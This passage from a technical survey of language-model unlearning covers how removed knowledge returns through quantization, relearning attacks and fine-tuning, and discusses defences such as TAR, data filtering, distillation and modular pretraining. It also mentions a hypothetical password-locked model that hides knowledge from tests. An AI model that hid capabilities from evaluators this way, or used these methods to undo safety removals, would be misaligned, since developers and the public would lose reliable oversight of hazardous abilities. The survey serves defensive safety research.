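Rounding adds no information about the articles and raised the control's score by only 3 points, so the recovered knowledge must have been in the unlearned weights. Rounding also undid some side effects of unlearning. For the first gradient-ascent model, the score on the articles it was supposed to remember rose from 34.2 to 47.7, nearly the quantized original's 48.2. We would expect this if rounding removes most of the update.

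Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They find that forgetting holds only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights, and that rounding pushes the model out of it. When they simulated the rounding during unlearning and changed only selected layers, the first gradient-ascent model's 4-bit score fell from 50.1 to 28.3, but its knowledge of the articles to be kept also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8.

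*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found a much smaller effect. The unlearning updates in Llama-3.1-8B were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between 4-bit values, which is about 0.00084. Yet rounding to 4 bits restored only about 5 to 7 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous biology.

So much forgetting can survive rounding partly because even a small update moves some weights across a rounding threshold. If weights lie at random positions between thresholds, an update 47 times smaller than the gap between thresholds still pushes about 2% of them across one. Each of those weights then changes by the full gap, 47 times the original update, so the average change stays the same, as it does when DARE drops most entries of an update and enlarges the rest. Rounding therefore adds noise to a small update but doesn't cancel it completely, and how much forgetting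 survives depends on how well the update works despite the noise.

The effect also depends on the unlearning method. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised four measures of forgotten material by 3 to 71 points after SimNPO but lowered all four by 3 to 11 points after RMU. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery for its own method. *DurableUn* (2026) finds 8-bit rounding harmless across seven methods and three datasets, consistent with the earlier result.

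Larger, more concentrated updates survive quantization better. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, preserved forgetting by putting the update into LoRA adapters, and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) preserved it by changing only a few layers. But surviving quantization doesn't show that a method erased anything. RMU does well on this test, yet Deeb and Roger, and also Che and colleagues, recovered most of the knowledge by retraining.

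### When relearning is slow

Some models relearn a removed capability no faster than a control. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) made small image generators forget the digit 1 or male faces, then retrained each one for 50 steps on 20 images of the forgotten kind. It did the same with a control trained only on the images to be kept, and compared how much the share of forgotten-kind images rose in each model's output.

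The unlearned models that still produced good images recovered 26–29% as much as the control for digits, but 133–153% as much for faces. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that their methods erased the digit but left information about the faces in the weights. Each figure comes from one run and 128 generated images, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

The result for digits contradicts the idea that unlearned models always relearn quickly. But a model that had simply lost the digit should relearn it about as fast as the control, giving a ratio near 100%. A much lower ratio suggests that unlearning left something behind that works against the digit, so slow relearning can be a sign of suppression too. It can also be a sign of damage, since the generator that Mandal and Gottwald ruined with plain gradient ascent recovered nothing.

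Poor training settings can also make a fine-tuning test miss information that is still in the model. Deeb and Roger recovered the information from a model treated with RepNoise, an unlearning method designed to withstand fine-tuning, after searching more widely over step sizes and training lengths. They also note that TAR, which did best against Che and colleagues' techniques, is vulnerable to fine-tuning methods that train few parameters. Even a thorough search can miss information if unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the model, because restoring some facts then doesn't restore the others.

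### What behaviour can establish

Deeb and Roger define complete removal in terms of information. Let $Y$ be the true answer to a question that nobody could guess, $\theta$ the trained weights, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero:

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

Suppose a model learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and that knowledge was then completely removed. The resulting weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the organization had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that year instead.

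If a model answers the held-out questions with high accuracy after retraining, the capability was not gone, provided the retraining data reveal nothing about the answers. Accuracy far below the level of guessing also shows that the capability remains, because a model that reliably picks the wrong year, 1949, over the correct one, 1948, still distinguishes the two.

Fast recovery is harder to interpret for connected knowledge and for skills. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) describes the held-out-facts test for a wider audience, and a commenter there raises this problem. If someone perfectly removed Harry Potter from a model, the model might still work out the missing facts from the surrounding knowledge and a little new text. Fast relearning would then not show that the removed facts were still there. Independent facts avoid this problem, but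 a skill such as coding can't be split into independent parts, because practice on some programs is supposed to help with others. A fair test for skills therefore needs a control model that never had the skill, and a large model that has learned everything except programming would be very expensive to make.

No behavioural test can prove that information is gone, because the definition covers every possible way of reading the weights and testers can try only some of them. In the comments on the same essay, Roger describes a hypothetical model that reveals information only after a secret password and resists all known fine-tuning. The relearning test would find nothing, although anyone with the password could get the answers. Retraining a model without the material is stronger evidence that it lacks the information, because this evidence comes from how the weights were made. Even that model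 might work out the answers from other information it learned, or read them in a prompt.

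## What makes a removal hard to undo?

Someone with a model's weights may find it hard to restore a capability even when a small change would be enough, because that change can be hard to find. The single multiplier that removed German from a small model came from a decomposition that processed 13 billion fragments of text. Larger changes can be easy to find. Fine-tuning can alter nearly every weight, yet Che and colleagues needed at most 16 steps of it to restore most of the hazardous biology knowledge that most unlearning methods had suppressed.

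Tamper resistance therefore has to be measured by the data and computation needed to restore the capability, and weighed against the other abilities the model loses. A model with random weights resists tampering well but is useless. Added resistance also stops helping once training a new model takes less data and computation than tampering with the existing one.

### Recovery from retained images alone

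Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forgotten data, which gave them a proper control. They trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, then tried to make it forget 500 of the 5,000 airplanes. They chose atypical airplanes because a network recognises a typical one whether or not it has trained on that picture. A network retrained without the 500 recognised slightly fewer than half of them.

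Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the forgotten airplanes to about that level. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned networks for ten passes over only the retained images. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes jumped to nearly 100% for several methods, including some that change the network's outputs on those images and some that change its activations. The retrained network's accuracy stayed about the same. The fine-tuning data included none of the forgotten airplanes, so the unlearned networks must have kept information about them. The same happened when the 500 forgotten images came from all ten classes.

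Fine-tuning on new photographs was slightly less effective at undoing the removal than fine-tuning on the retained ones, which the network had already been trained on. A plausible reason is that the original weights worked well for the retained images, so training on those images again moves the weights back towards their original values. Rounding the weights didn't restore the forgotten images, although it often restores forgotten text in language models.

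### Distance and barriers in weight space

Siddiqui and colleagues then looked for a property of the weights that predicts which networks recover. One candidate was the straight-line distance $\|\theta_\text{unl}-\theta_\text{orig}\|_2$ between the unlearned and original weights. Methods that moved the weights further were generally harder to reverse, and the easiest to reverse were those that moved them only a little.

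The other candidate was linear mode connectivity. To test it, one mixes the two sets of weights,

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_\text{orig}+\alpha\,\theta_\text{unl},$$

and measures accuracy as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, the two networks are linearly connected. If it collapses in between, a barrier separates them. A barrier separated the original network from the retrained one, even though both had started from the same random weights. There was none between the original and the networks that recovered most easily, so further training could take those networks straight back without making them worse on the way.

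The researchers built three unlearning methods on these findings. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repairs the damage by training on the retained images. In a network with 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the weights a distance of about 66. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retained images while rewarding distance from the original weights. Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) creates a barrier between the original network and the unlearned one by raising the error at their midpoint.

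Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. CBFT resisted less well. It produced the largest barrier, but its weights had not moved very far. The distance the weights moved therefore predicted resistance better than the size of the barrier did. The networks that resisted best also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

Moving the weights far from their original values can't by itself make a removal hard to undo. Renumbering the units in a layer, along with their connections, moves the weights a long way without changing any output, and the renumbered network would relearn exactly as fast as the original. The evidence on distance is also a correlation across about a dozen methods for making small classifiers forget particular photographs, a much narrower task than forgetting a subject or a skill. Adding noise probably works because it overwrites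 stored details that the repair training never supplies again. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a similar idea, repeatedly mixing a model's weights with random ones.

### Directions that relearning reverses slowly

The direction of a change may matter as well as its size. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on the text it was supposed to forget and found that a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation in its activations. Unlearning moved the activations mainly along these directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along the many minor directions.

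Their explanation is that nearly every example uses the dominant directions, so all the examples in a relearning set push the activations back the same way. In a simplified model of training, the share of the movement along direction $k$ that $T$ steps of relearning reverse is about

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Suppose a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the dominant direction, it has reversed only 2.3% along the minor one.

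Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) applies this idea by removing the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning objective. Xiao and colleagues combined it with existing methods and tested recovery as Deeb and Roger had, by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and asking about others. The table shows results for four-choice cybersecurity questions. MLP Breaking unlearns by pushing MLP outputs away from their original directions. CIR, which Sondej and Yang introduced in 2025, removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

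| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Cybersecurity after unlearning | Cybersecurity after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 57.6% | |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

With both additions, the model's accuracy after relearning was not far above guessing, and its general knowledge was almost intact. This is a much better tradeoff than weight noise gave in the image classifiers. But without CIR, MCU lowered accuracy after relearning only slightly, by less than 4 points here and by less than 1 point when the researchers combined it with RMU. The results support avoiding dominant directions, which CIR also does, but most of the benefit came from CIR. One reason may be that MCU restricts only the objective, so the resulting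 weight changes can still move activations along dominant directions.

### Training against simulated tampering

Another approach is to rehearse the attack during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced such a method, called TAR for "tampering attack resistance". It starts with a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning. At each step, TAR fine-tunes a temporary copy on the removed subject, measures how much the copy has recovered, and adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less. In symbols, it looks for

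$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_\text{TR}\,\mathbb E_\text{attack}\big[\mathcal L_\text{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_\text{retain}\,\mathcal L_\text{retain}(\theta).$$

The first term is low when the tampered copies' predictions about the removed subject remain uncertain. The second is low when the model still predicts other text well and its activations on that text have changed little. Tracing how each original weight affects a copy after 64 steps of fine-tuning would take a lot of computation, so TAR approximates this by applying the copy's gradient to the original weights.

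The choice of objective mattered a lot. When the researchers rewarded high error in copies of the model under simulated attack, the model learned to make the error rise sharply during the first few steps, after which the copies recovered. Rewarding uncertainty worked throughout the attack.

The 2024 version of the paper reported resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the version published in 2025 claims only "hundreds of steps". The table shows its results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 26 simulated attackers for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects.

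| Removed subject | Other knowledge, before and after TAR | Subject before TAR | Subject after TAR | Average after tampering | Most effective tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3% → 54.7% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 68% |
| Chemistry | 68.2% → 56.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 38% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% → 60.7% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 36% |

On average, TAR did far better than RMU, under which biology accuracy returned to 64.9%. But an attacker can keep the best of many attempts, so the last column is the better measure. Six of the 26 attacks on the biology model brought accuracy above 50%, and one restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues attribute the failures partly to fine-tuning settings unlike those TAR had trained against. The model's accuracy on other knowledge also fell by 10.6 points on average.

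Other researchers have reported weaker results for TAR. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left it out of its comparisons because it took a lot of compute, was delicate, and had done poorly in two earlier evaluations, one of them by Che and colleagues. When Siddiqui and colleagues applied TAR to unlearned image classifiers, it did not make the unlearning harder to undo, while Weight Dist Reg and CBFT usually made it much harder.

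In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested refusal in 21 open-weight models, five of which were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, including TAR. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each model, trying 40 settings for each. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how far the answers complied with a request and how specific and convincing they were. For every model, the most harmful result scored above 0.74, counting only results that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%.

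The search over settings helps explain why defences look stronger in the papers that introduce them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that these papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while in other researchers' tests the best methods resisted several hundred. Hossain and colleagues' own results concern refusal, though, and don't show how easily a model regains removed knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning as an unsolved problem.

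### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep a model from learning the material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to hazardous biology. The filter flagged documents with at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training documents. Another version used a small classifier to decide which of the flagged documents in the last part of training to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

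The filtered models did no worse on general tests. They resisted fine-tuning on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times more than models protected by the best post-training methods in the study. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change their biology scores, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. These results are strong compared with those for unlearning, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models had trained on, and each fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two processors.

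Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a relevant passage, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage.

Filtering has also worked in protein language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. It did not make them worse at predicting other proteins.

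How hard a removal is to undo depends on more than how much information is missing. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) mixed pre-training on filtered text with steps that actively suppress medical knowledge. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, the resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one trained only on filtered text. A model that never saw a text can't hold any information specific to it, so suppression can't have left less than filtering did. The additional resistance must come from how the weights respond to further training.

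A model can relearn more slowly even when it has lost no information. As a toy example, suppose a weight $w$ is replaced with the product $0.1\times v$, where $v$ starts at $10w$ and only $v$ can change. The outputs stay the same, but a step of plain gradient descent moves the product only a hundredth as far as it would have moved $w$. Taking larger steps or multiplying the two numbers back into a single weight removes the slowdown.

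*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) applies this kind of argument to the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Rewriting the unfiltered model's parameters in a different form took little compute and reproduced the filtered model's apparent tamper resistance. The paper suggests that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once one accounts for this effect.

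That is a serious objection to counting fine-tuning steps at fixed settings, but it doesn't show that the filtered models contain the missing biology. Someone tampering with an unfiltered model only has to bring out facts it already contains, but would have to supply those facts to a filtered one. Retraining both models on some facts and testing them on unrelated ones would measure this difference more directly.

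### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Filtering the training data requires a way to label all of it and a new pre-training run. Lee, Foote and colleagues looked for a less demanding method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher).

Researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs in both languages were almost identical. When fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it quickly. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The two imitators behaved alike before fine-tuning, so the difference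 must come from what the bilingual model's weights had kept from its earlier training.

In practice there is no English-only teacher, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then distilled the result into a model with random weights. The student copied the teacher's suppressed behaviour without acquiring its hidden ability in Korean, and it relearned Korean much more slowly than the teacher did. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pre-training data. In a similar experiment with arithmetic, a teacher that had forgotten multiplication and division less cleanly produced a student that was less resistant to relearning them.

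Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_\text{start}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_\text{unl}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. Distillation then repairs the damage. With $\alpha=0$ the weights are unchanged, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ the student starts from nothing. More damage gave more resistance but took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation.

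The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model trained on ordinary text. Shrinking every weight by a quarter and then distilling slowed the return of hazardous knowledge, but left the model's MMLU score 4.88% lower on average. Other robust unlearning methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower score to too little distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as pre-training.

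### Putting a capability where it can be deleted

A developer who controls pre-training can also steer a capability into chosen weights, so they know which weights to target if they later want to remove it. In LACUNA, an unlearning method given the right location did far better than methods that had to find it.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues divide a model's weights into two groups, $\theta_\text{retain}$ and $\theta_\text{forget}$. Training on text about the unwanted subject updates only $\theta_\text{forget}$. While the model trains on other text, the method sets $\theta_\text{forget}$ to zero so the rest of the model learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets $\theta_\text{forget}$ to zero permanently. The method blocks updates to individual weights but lets error signals pass through the whole network. An earlier method, gradient routing,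 blocked those signals, which disrupted learning elsewhere and let more of the unwanted material into the other weights.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add separate small modules for each capability. In their method, GRAM, the MLP in each layer becomes

$$h_\text{out}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_\text{in}).$$

Here $E_1$ is a large core that is always on, every other $E_i$ is a small module for one subject, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is in use and 0 otherwise. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Virology text always updated the virology modules and updated the rest of the model half the time. During some of the training on general text, they also turned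 on the modules for a randomly chosen subject, so that the core would work with or without them.

Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same prediction error. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as the ordinary one. In a small test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on general stories and 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, while filtering scored 0.96 on both. One deleted topic scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. Scores for deleted topics don't fall to zero because knowing how stories work in general helps a model predict stories on those topics too.

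GRAM also matched filtering on the four real subjects, and it covered every combination of them with one training run, while filtering needed a separate run for each of the five combinations the researchers tested. After fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, GRAM models regained about as little of the deleted subjects as filtered models did. The same fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of ordinary unlearning. The separation between kept and deleted subjects grew with model size, up to 5 billion parameters, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. LoRA adapters trained on top of a filtered model isolated single subjects about as well, but usually lost performance when several were on at once.

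When half the training data had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering, which treats unlabelled text as safe. GRAM scored 0.60 on the deleted subjects and filtering scored 0.85, where lower is better. Roland and colleagues think that labelled text makes a module specialise in a subject, and that unlabelled text on that subject then mostly updates the same module, but they haven't tested this directly.

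Keeping each subject in a small part of the model helps the defender here. Each subject's modules hold 49.2 million weights, about 6% of the model, and specifying which modules to delete takes only a few bits. To restore the subject, someone who receives the model without those modules would need the values of all the deleted weights, or enough data and computation to train the model on the subject again.

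It is less clear how much computation relearning would take. GRAM's test used half a million tokens, about one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect that larger efforts would recover part of the knowledge. Roland and colleagues measured prediction error rather than task performance, and they don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

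### Limiting a model without erasing anything

A developer who keeps the weights private can leave GRAM's modules in place and switch them on only for authorised users. This is access control, and it protects a capability only while the developer controls how the model runs. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, propose a more general version, which they call least-privilege language models. They rewrite a weight matrix as an ordered sum of column-times-row products and use only the first $g$ of them:

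$$W(g)=\sum_{i=1}^{g}b_i a_i^\top .$$

The system chooses the rank $g$ for each request, so it might use a low rank for a simple question and a high rank for a difficult one. Further training makes the model usable at different ranks. Lowering $g$ limits the computations the model can perform, and in the researchers' tests it could suppress chosen capabilities with limited damage to others. But the design is meant to be reversible, and the unused products stay in memory. Anyone who obtained the full set of weights could restore the model by setting $g$ to its maximum, without any training.
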